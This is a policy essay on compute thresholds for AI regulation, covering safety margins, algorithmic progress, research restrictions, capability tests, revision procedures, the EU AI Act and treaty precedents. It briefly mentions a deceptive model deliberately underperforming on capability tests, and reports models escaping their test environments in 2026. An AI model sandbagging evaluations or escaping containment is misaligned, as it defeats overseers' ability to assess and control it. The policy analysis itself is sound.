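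That drawback can be large. Heim and Koessler considered where a regulator might have set a threshold in 2024, when the leading models took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A threshold between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ would have given a large "margin of safety", but of their options it was also the most likely to burden companies whose models turned out to be harmless. MIRI's ceiling is at the bottom of that range, and it forbids training above that level, whereas Heim and Koessler had reporting and testing in mind.

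A sudden improvement can also use up much of a large margin. MIRI cites an estimate that the Transformer design alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That would have cut a tenfold margin to about 1.4, which would last less than four months if algorithms then improved threefold a year.

A wide margin delays the need to lower the limit, but it also makes raising it later more likely. The more harmless work a rule forbids, the more people will ask for exceptions, and better evidence about which models are safe will strengthen their case. The margin doesn't change which activities the rule covers, so even a very low limit on training leaves inference unrestricted.

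### Restricting the research that moves the line

Governments could try to stop AI methods from improving instead of lowering the threshold to keep up with them. MIRI considers this necessary because AI improves through both compute and algorithms, so a limit on compute alone would not stop algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, the minimum cluster size that governments monitor has to fall just as fast. Starting from the 16 chips in the draft treaty, it would fall to about five chips after one year and a single chip after two and a half. MIRI doubts that anybody could monitor consumer computers and thinks it would be wrong to try.

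Slowing research makes a fixed boundary last much longer than widening the margin does. If restrictions slowed research so that the compute needed fell by a factor of 1.2 each year instead of 3, a tenfold margin would last more than twelve years instead of about two.

It is uncertain whether inspectors could enforce such restrictions. MIRI would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and inspections of medium-sized training runs, which would be allowed to use only approved methods. An unfamiliar method in one of these runs would be evidence of forbidden research. Barnett adds that few people can advance the leading models, so other countries might notice if a government recruited them for a secret project. But researchers can move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and governments that keep inspectors out of military data centres may also keep them out of classified research. A state with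 no secret programme would then have no good way to prove that it had none.

MIRI concedes that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". It hopes the restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI, but accepts that they might have to be broad within it. Broad restrictions would be a loss, because a method that makes training cheaper also helps a university or hospital with a small budget. MIRI also acknowledges that an authoritarian government could misuse the tracking of researchers. It replies that racing towards superintelligence carries a greater risk of concentrated power, but this argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is a serious prospect.

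MIRI cites existing US restrictions on publishing some nuclear research as a precedent. The secrecy agreement on centrifuges shows that such controls can delay a technology, but that a single employee can defeat them.

Even the proposal's supporters expect that revision may still be needed under a research ban. MIRI wants officials to monitor permitted training partly so that they can track any progress despite the ban and adjust the thresholds. The list of forbidden topics might also have to grow, because the proposed restrictions focus on today's kind of machine learning and a different approach could also lead to superintelligence. A successful ban would make threshold changes less frequent, but someone would also have to keep the list of forbidden topics up to date.

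### A criterion in place of a list

A law could forbid any model that gives substantial help to somebody making a biological weapon. This wording would stay correct even if better algorithms changed how much compute such a model needed. The board's 1946 test of physical incapability also lasted, although some of the list entries based on it failed.

The weakness of a criterion is that somebody has to run tests to find out which models meet it, and a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own models. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them. Very few companies reported anything under it.

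Heim and Koessler describe several problems with capability tests. Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change a model's answer. A company might design a model to do badly on a test, and a deceptive model might do badly on purpose. It is also hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, because the testers may have failed to bring it out. The worst errors in these tests will therefore tend to be judging a model safer than it is.

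Tests also come late. Developers can estimate a training run's compute before it begins, but they can test a model's abilities only once there is a model to test. By then a dangerous model may exist, and somebody may have copied it. MIRI notes that governments would then have to control inference as well as training, which is much more intrusive. Forecasts could help, but Heim and Koessler found that forecasters disagreed too much to be reliable.

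Testers also cannot look for a danger that nobody has thought of. A criterion based on overall risk would in principle include unknown dangers, since it concerns harm rather than any particular skill. But there is little historical data on harm from general-purpose AI, and such harm could occur in a huge number of ways, so Heim and Koessler would let risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them. Two years later, Barnett still found it hard to translate test results into a level of risk. He warned that governments might recognise a dangerous threshold only after somebody had crossed it.

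One possible compromise is to set the threshold in effective compute, which adjusts a model's training compute for better methods. If today's methods are three times as efficient as those of a reference year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁴. Such a threshold would not need lowering each time algorithms improved. But somebody would have to keep measuring the improvement, and the published estimates that Barnett cites differ by a factor of 20. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute for now, because nobody has agreed on how to measure it and outsiders would need access to company secrets.

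A criterion is therefore the best way to avoid rewriting a law's numbers and categories, but someone still has to update the tests used to apply it, replacing benchmarks that have become too easy and adding tests for new dangers. If nobody has that job, the law's wording may stay correct for decades without telling a developer what is allowed.

### Rules based on the developer

A government could also regulate companies above a certain size, whatever methods they use. The policy writer Dean Ball offers a good argument for this in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, although he doesn't recommend it himself. American banking law imposes stricter supervision on large banks, and companies generally want to grow even if growth brings more rules. But companies already want to reduce what they spend on compute, and a compute threshold gives them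 another reason to use less.

A rule for large companies could also cover everything they do, including distillation and long inference. Better algorithms would not take a company out of the rule's scope.

But a company's size is a poor guide to whether it can build a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek as a small organisation with an influential model, and note that even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small if regulators count employees. Counting employees could also burden a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI. They therefore consider general thresholds based on company size undesirable.

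Spending is closer to the activity, but a fixed spending limit goes out of date faster than a compute threshold. Suppose a list lets anyone spend up to $1 million on training, and a dangerous model costs $10 million. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and chip performance per dollar by 49 percent, the cost of that model falls by a factor of about 4.5 a year. The tenfold margin then lasts about a year and a half, compared with just over two years for a tenfold margin measured in FLOP.

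Rules based on the developer make more sense when the aim is to place duties on large companies. They are a poor fit for a list of safe activities because they would let small developers do anything they could afford.

### Dropping compute thresholds

Some critics would rather stop relying on compute than keep adjusting a threshold. Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed number. When she wrote her essay, no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. She also shows that small models often beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent as many parameters.

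That comparison is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters. A small model trained on a lot of text can take as much compute as a large one trained on little. Hooker's wider point still holds, since better data and training methods do reduce the compute needed. She still recommends a threshold, but one that adjusts automatically to the models released each year and is combined with an index of several measures.

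Ball goes further and would stop using compute to decide which models to regulate. He argues that if regulators raise the compute threshold along with the leading models, they will regulate only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they keep it fixed, they will eventually regulate much of the industry. He would keep some reporting duties for the largest training runs and otherwise rely on existing law, technical standards and guidance on safety testing. Part of his case in 2024 was that advanced AI had not yet caused obvious harm, which is harder to argue after the incidents of 2026.

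Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks how a compute threshold can be used. They agree that compute is a very crude measure of risk, and would use it only as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine what further precautions were needed. American environmental regulators similarly check first whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and assess the risk thoroughly only if it does. The European Union's AI Act also lets a developer whose model exceeds its compute threshold argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

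A threshold used only as a filter does little damage when it catches a harmless model. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) says a mistaken registration requirement results in some unnecessary paperwork. It adds that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments have agencies that can evaluate risk well. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, defends the filter by arguing that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first.

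Using a compute threshold as a first filter, followed by more careful tests, is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover too much. It is a less convincing answer to the complaint that they cover too little, because a dangerous model below the threshold never gets the more careful tests. Even if new dangers appear first in the largest models, this problem remains once a smaller developer can reproduce them below the threshold.

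The reply also gives little support to a static list, where the threshold alone determines what is allowed. Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder a measure is, the less demanding the rules attached to it should be. By that standard, MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP is easier to justify than its ban above 10²⁴. MIRI could answer that tests come too late if the danger is irreversible, and that compute is one of the few things officials can measure beforehand. That would be a reason to accept a crude limit, but it doesn't explain why the limit should stay unchanged.

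Neither side of this dispute defends a permanent compute threshold. Heim and Koessler think compute thresholds will very likely need updating. Bommasani and colleagues received more than 60 responses to a draft of their report for California, and found a consensus that thresholds cannot be static, even though respondents disagreed about whether compute thresholds were worth having.

### When the purpose changes

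Even a boundary based on physics can become wrong for a new purpose. The board allowed tracers because they could not contribute to a fission bomb. If governments instead wanted to stop people from scattering radioactive material in a city, they would have to reconsider medical and industrial sources, although the physics had not changed.

The purpose of an AI list might widen in the same way. MIRI intends its restrictions to last until people can develop superintelligence safely, but it suggests that leaders may also want to deal with unemployment or the concentration of power before lifting them. A list with a wide margin against superintelligence may not address either problem. A capability criterion would have to test for different capabilities, and a ban on research into better algorithms might not protect jobs that existing models can do.

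The finished X-ray model is safe if the danger is a cyberattack, and better algorithms won't change that. It might still miss pneumonia more often in some groups of patients than in others. Anyone writing a list to prevent unfair treatment would have to judge the model by its errors, however little compute it used.

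## How revision can be built into a boundary

A government can replace an outdated list by passing a new law, and treaty members can negotiate a new one. Both take years, and nobody is obliged to start. A revision procedure settles in advance who will review the list, when, and what they may change on their own authority. The 1946 board demanded constant re-examination but did not settle most of these questions.

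Rule-makers can choose from five main designs: reviews on fixed dates, reviews triggered by a particular event, a number tied to a measurement, a standing technical body that may change the list, and expiry unless somebody renews the list. Most real rules combine two or three.

### How each design works

A fixed review date makes officials look at the list even if nobody has complained about it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed reviewing the European Union's compute threshold twice a year. They were outside experts advising the European Commission, the EU's executive. Their reviewers would count the models above the threshold, examine what recent models have become able to do, and collect evidence of more efficient algorithms. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and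 Compute Accounting*, also suggest updates every three or six months. But people can meet on schedule and still fail to agree. The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a review conference every five years, and the conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed result.

Some changes can't wait for the next scheduled review, so Erben and colleagues would also let officials call one when something new happens. For a list of safe AI activities, the trigger might be a model trained below the threshold that passes a test for a dangerous skill. One of the study's proposals would help officials notice such a model, although it is meant to catch false declarations. Regulators would compare each model's performance with the compute its developer reported, and investigate any model that does unusually well. If the developer reported honestly, the regulators have found a more efficient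 method, which reviewers need to know about. A review triggered by an event may still come too late, because the first event anyone notices may be the harm itself.

An indexed number changes by a formula. Suppose a list permits training runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP, and the least compute with which anyone has reached a chosen test score is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A year later somebody reaches the same score with 8 × 10²³, a fifth as much. The threshold then also falls to a fifth, or 2 × 10²³. In general,

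new threshold = old threshold × (compute needed now ÷ compute needed before)

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar as part of a worldwide system for halting large training runs. It would adjust the limit when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than any earlier model. It would measure performance with broad tests of ability, because tests for particular dangers miss the ones nobody has thought of, and keep a substantial safety margin because the broad tests are imprecise.

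An index can only account for methods that people have disclosed. If a company keeps a better method secret, the threshold stays too high for that company. The measurement may also be wrong. If the compute needed really falls by a factor of 6 a year and the index records a factor of 3, the error doubles every year and uses up a tenfold margin in a little over three years. Better measurements would require experiments in which researchers train similar models with and without a given improvement. Erben and colleagues consider such experiments too expensive for most researchers and ask whether regulators could fund some.

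Their study also offers an alternative, which is to set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. With that threshold, a tenfold margin on a list of safe activities would last only about ten months if, each year, the largest runs grew fivefold and the compute needed for a dangerous capability fell by two-thirds.

Unlike an index, which follows a formula, a standing technical body can use judgement, and it can change the wording of an entry as well as a number. MIRI's draft treaty gives its technical body power over the thresholds, which many expert bodies don't have. The EU's scientific panel on AI, whose members the Commission appointed in June 2026, gives advice and warns of risks. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it helped write the questions that EU officials sent to OpenAI and Anthropic after models had escaped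 their test environments that year. The panel can therefore respond to events within weeks, but it can't change the rules itself.

The effect of an expiry date depends on what expires. If each permission on a list lapses after two years, any activity that nobody has re-examined becomes restricted, which gives the people who want to continue it a reason to ask for a review. If the restrictions lapse instead, everything they covered becomes legal unless someone renews them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had this second kind of expiry clause. After 25 years, its members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for further periods, and in 1995 they made it permanent. The law behind American export controls did expire, in 1994, but President Clinton kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency, so the deadline didn't force Congress to reconsider them.

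Al Ramiah and colleagues list a technical version of expiry called offline licensing, in which a chip stops doing certain work unless it receives a new licence. They also list limits built permanently into the hardware, which would be very difficult to revise because every chip already sold would keep the old limit. They admit that several of these mechanisms, especially those that change the hardware, aren't ready for use.

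### Changing the way people count

A compute threshold consists of a number and a rule about which operations count towards it. If officials are allowed to change only the number, developers can move their work to operations that don't count.

Casper and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3 as an example. Its widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose output DeepSeek used to train V3. They would count everything a developer spends to produce the finished system, including on training a teacher model. Under that rule, a developer could no longer keep a distilled model below MIRI's monitoring threshold by leaving out its teacher.

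They exempt models and data that anyone can download for free, because the records behind them are often poor. This creates another gap, since a company could publish a half-finished model and then continue training it without counting the first half. They suggest that regulators might close this gap by counting whatever the same company released in, for example, the previous six months. Exempting other people's open-weight models would still leave a serious gap in a list of safe activities, because learning from such a model is one of the easiest ways to get a dangerous capability with little compute.

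They would also set separate limits on compute and on cost, either of which could bring a project under the rules. A developer who faces only one limit can get around it by switching between text written by a model, which is cheap but takes a lot of computation, and text written by people, which is expensive but takes none. By contrast, the final version of California's vetoed 2024 bill covered a model only if its training exceeded both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, as Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues record in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Falling chip prices would therefore have removed models from its scope even if their training compute stayed the same.

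Erben and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a permanent counting rule. Every definition gives developers a reason to prefer methods that fall outside it, and they expect that new methods could undermine the rules in less than a year. They say their own recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, before models trained to reason at length became common. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, used about 20 percent of its compute after the main training run, while earlier models had used only a small share at that stage.

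### How long a number has to last

The time between changes determines how large a safety margin a threshold needs. Suppose officials estimate where danger begins, a new threshold takes effect after a delay of d years, and another one replaces it n years after that. By then the estimate is n + d years old. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, the margin has to be at least

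margin needed = g^(n + d)

The table gives this margin for two of the lower published estimates of g.

| Years between changes, including delay | Margin needed if g = 3 | Margin needed if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 7,776 |
| 2 | 9 | 36 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| ½ | 1.7 | 2.4 |

If danger begins at 10²⁵ FLOP and g is 6, a treaty that its members can change only every five years needs a threshold of about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. If they can change it every year, the threshold can be about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost 1,300 times as high. Frequent revision therefore helps developers as well as people who fear AI, because a rule that officials can correct soon doesn't have to be as strict.

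The delay in making a change matters as much as the interval between reviews. Suppose officials review a threshold twice a year, but need a year to draft each change and must then allow three months for objections. With the six months between reviews, the total is a year and nine months, so the margin has to be about 7 if g is 3 and 23 if g is 6. Reviewing four times a year lowers these margins to about 5 and 15. Keeping two reviews a year but cutting the drafting time to six months lowers them to about 4 and 9.

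Even a list revised every year would need either some extra margin or a way to call a review early, in case AI improves suddenly.

### What the first AI laws do

The AI laws with compute thresholds impose duties, such as testing a model or reporting accidents, above the threshold, but they don't declare the work below it safe. The EU can also place its stricter duties on an individual model under the threshold. Pistillo and colleagues likewise want compute thresholds to serve only as a first filter, with a mechanism for updates. An outdated threshold does less damage in such a law than in a list of safe activities, so the laws are more useful as evidence of how governments handle an update clause than as templates for the list.

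The EU's AI Act has the most explicit revision clause. Under Article 51(3), quoted in Fenwick & West's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to make it "reflect the state of the art". The law firm Pinsent Masons describes this as a statutory duty, not just a power. The Commission amends the threshold through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. The European Parliament and the member governments then have three months to object, and can extend that period by another three.

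The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to update the threshold, without specifying whether it should go up or down. The EU aims to identify the most advanced models, and nearly everyone who has asked for a change wants a higher threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, because a threshold of 10²⁵ would include many earlier models that probably pose no systemic risk. They think a compute threshold works best if it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

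Governments had been asking for an update well before that. France wanted one urgently, according to MLex, a news service that covers regulation. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. Outside experts who had helped draft the EU's code of practice for AI models also called for a higher threshold that month, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025).

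LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal Commission note from February 2026 that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, called the threshold outdated and expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the changes described in Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* mainly concern other parts. In late November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) didn't mention a new threshold either, so there is no sign that the Commission had used its power by then.

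Negotiators had agreed on the number in December 2023, almost three years earlier. Over that time, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen by a factor of about 26 if g is 3, and about 200 if g is 6. The delay has been fairly harmless in the EU, where too many developers have to test and report as a result. If the same number had marked the upper limit of safe work, the same delay would have left increasingly capable models unsupervised. The European experience also shows that an update clause can go unused for years even when the body legally responsible for it is willing to act and has expert advice and political support.

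California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change these definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, the day New York's RAISE Act, which also uses 10²⁶, takes effect. As a result, neither state had much opportunity to revise its threshold by late 2026.

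American federal AI rules haven't lasted long enough to test their update clauses. President Biden's short-lived executive order left room for changes, and so did a later rule on AI exports. Kumar and Manning note that officials could have adjusted the export rule in either direction, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw it.

### Export limits on computers

The closest precedent for a compute threshold is American control of computer exports in the 1990s. Officials worried that fast computers would help other countries design nuclear weapons and break codes. They rated machines in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of speed, whereas training compute measures the total number of operations. From 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell computers rated above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian customers in China, Russia, India or Pakistan.

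By 1999 ordinary manufacturers expected to sell machines near the limits in large numbers, and the government promised to review the limits every six months. It raised them five times between July 1999 and January 2002, when the limit for these countries reached 190,000 MTOPS. That was 27 times the 1996 limit, an increase of about 70% a year.

Frequent revision of a computing threshold is therefore possible, but these revisions followed what the market could supply rather than a change in the danger. A computer that could help to design a weapon in 1996 could do so just as well in 2002. Officials raised the limit because buyers could get such machines from many sellers, or link several slower ones together, so a licence requirement no longer did much to restrict access. In 2001 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the justification for the latest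 relaxation inadequate. Five years later officials replaced the MTOPS measure.

Exporters had a strong commercial interest in every increase in the computer limits. A list of safe AI activities would mostly need reductions, which would take away something people already use. The increases are therefore weak evidence that officials could make reductions equally often.

### Lists in three treaties

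The International Atomic Energy Agency's Model Additional Protocol of 1997 requires states to report more of their nuclear activities and trade, and two annexes list what they must report, including the manufacture of centrifuge parts. The agency's Board of Governors can amend these lists on the advice of an expert group, and a change takes effect after four months. At the rates assumed for AI, a limit would need a margin of only a factor of 1.4 to 1.8 to allow for a four-month delay. Yet the board does not appear to have changed the annexes in their first 25 years, whether because it saw little need or because it was reluctant to act. The governments that coordinate nuclear export controls, by contrast, have revised their own lists repeatedly.

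The Chemical Weapons Convention shows what can happen when states revise a list only after an event. The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check. Soviet chemists developed a group of nerve agents known as Novichoks in the 1970s and 1980s, and one of the chemists revealed the programme in 1992. The schedules did not include these agents when the convention came into force in 1997. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury. In November 2019 the convention's members changed the schedules for the first time, adding the group to the strictest one with effect from June 2020.

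The revision took about 27 months from the attack, and by then people outside Russia had known of the agents for more than 25 years. An AI threshold that took 27 months to change would need a margin of about 12 if g is 3, or about 56 if g is 6. The gap in the schedules did less harm than it might have, because the convention forbids using any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is scheduled. An AI list would need a similar general prohibition to get the same protection.

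Governments have repeatedly tightened the numerical limits in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. At first it required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members decided to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Expert panels assess the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. The members can then adjust the required reductions for substances already on the list, by a two-thirds majority if they can't reach consensus. An adjustment binds every member after six months, without ratification.

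Adding a new substance to the Montreal Protocol takes a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Changing a number is therefore much easier than changing a category. An AI treaty could copy this division, but its categories might need to change quickly too, for example if inference became as important as training. Ozone negotiators also had an advantage that AI negotiators may lack, because chemical companies had developed substitutes for CFCs and could profit from a ban. A developer who has to train with less compute has nothing comparable to sell.

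### Capture and pressure

People who distrust revision point out that AI companies have more money and technical knowledge than the officials who would make the revisions. The officials might come to depend on the companies and move the boundary to suit them, which economists call regulatory capture.

In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, published advice on how to count compute. Casper and colleagues found that it would let developers leave out the compute used to train a teacher model. A counting rule like this gets less public attention than the threshold itself but may affect more models. Casper's group isn't neutral either, since one member works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, and the institute funds the other two. Regulators also rely heavily on what companies tell them. Uuk describes an open letter from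 November 2026 that urges the EU to develop its own ways of checking developers' claims about compute and test results.

A static list is also open to capture, because companies can lobby the people who write it. If they succeed, their version stays in force, whereas other people can correct a revisable list. Erben and colleagues would make false reports harder by asking developers for two estimates of training compute, one based on the chips used and the other on the size of the model and its training data. A large difference between the two would prompt questions.

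Governments can also press for a looser list. France and Germany asked for a higher EU threshold partly to help their own companies, although independent experts wanted a higher threshold too. A regulator with a small staff also benefits from a higher threshold because it has fewer models to examine. The experts who had worked on the EU's code recognised this problem and asked for a dramatic increase in the staff of the Commission's AI Office. For a list of safe activities, adding staff would be better than loosening the list.

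### Uncertainty and vetoes

Companies have difficulty planning around a rule that can change every six months. European lawmakers took this seriously when they postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act's key duties* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in December 2025 member states complained that the Commission's plan for the delay lacked clear criteria and predictability. The final law set fixed dates instead of tying the start to the readiness of technical standards, according to *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026).

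Companies can plan around a changing number if they know how and when it will change. An index published in advance is more predictable than a committee's judgement, and a rule can also give companies notice of each change. Erben and colleagues estimate that about one to three weeks before a model's main training run begins, its developer knows that the model will exceed a threshold. With three months' notice, a change would therefore seldom interrupt a run under way, unless the run was very long. Three months wouldn't help a company that had spent years building a data centre for larger runs. Each extra month of notice also increases the margin the threshold needs.

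A single state may also be able to block a change to an international list. Russia objected to the first Western proposal on Novichoks, and the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention settled the matter only when they adopted a second, Russian proposal along with it. Majority voting, as in the Montreal Protocol, prevents one state from blocking a change, but a powerful state that loses a vote may leave the treaty. A limit on AI training without the United States or China would not restrain the countries with most of the world's computing power.

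### Making it easier to tighten than to loosen

If setting a threshold too high could be catastrophic and setting it too low would mainly cost money, the procedure can make the threshold easier to lower than to raise, because governments can later lift an unnecessarily strict limit but nobody can recall a released model. A technical body might lower the threshold immediately on its own authority, but need the member governments' approval to raise it.

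The American computer limits had a mild version of such a rule. In 1997 Congress required the president to report to it and then wait 180 days before raising one of the main limits for countries such as China and Russia. As the limits fell further behind the market, Congress shortened the wait to 60 days. A waiting period can slow officials down, but it may not last if the legislature also wants looser limits.

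A list that is easy to tighten and hard to loosen could also become stricter every time somebody is alarmed, and so lose public support, as the 1946 board had feared. American drug law deals with a similar problem by making urgent restrictions temporary. Officials can quickly ban a new drug for two years, extendable by one, while they go through the slower procedure for a permanent ban. An AI body could similarly be allowed to lower a threshold at once, with the stricter limit lapsing unless the member governments confirm it.

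Treaty members could also agree in advance that the threshold will fall every year unless they vote to stop it. A state that blocks every decision would then get a lower threshold, not the old one. The scheduled fall also reduces the margin that the threshold needs. If it falls by a factor of s each year, the margin only has to cover the difference between the schedule and the real progress:

margin needed = (g / s)^(n + d)

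With a five-year review and g equal to 6, a threshold that falls threefold each year needs a margin of 32, whereas a fixed threshold needs 7,776. If progress turned out to be only twofold a year, after five years the threshold would be about 7.6 times stricter than necessary, and the members could raise it at the review.

The schedule would soon make the threshold very difficult to enforce. If the threshold started at the 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft, it would fall to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years, and the 16 chips that the draft leaves unmonitored could complete a training run of that size in three days.
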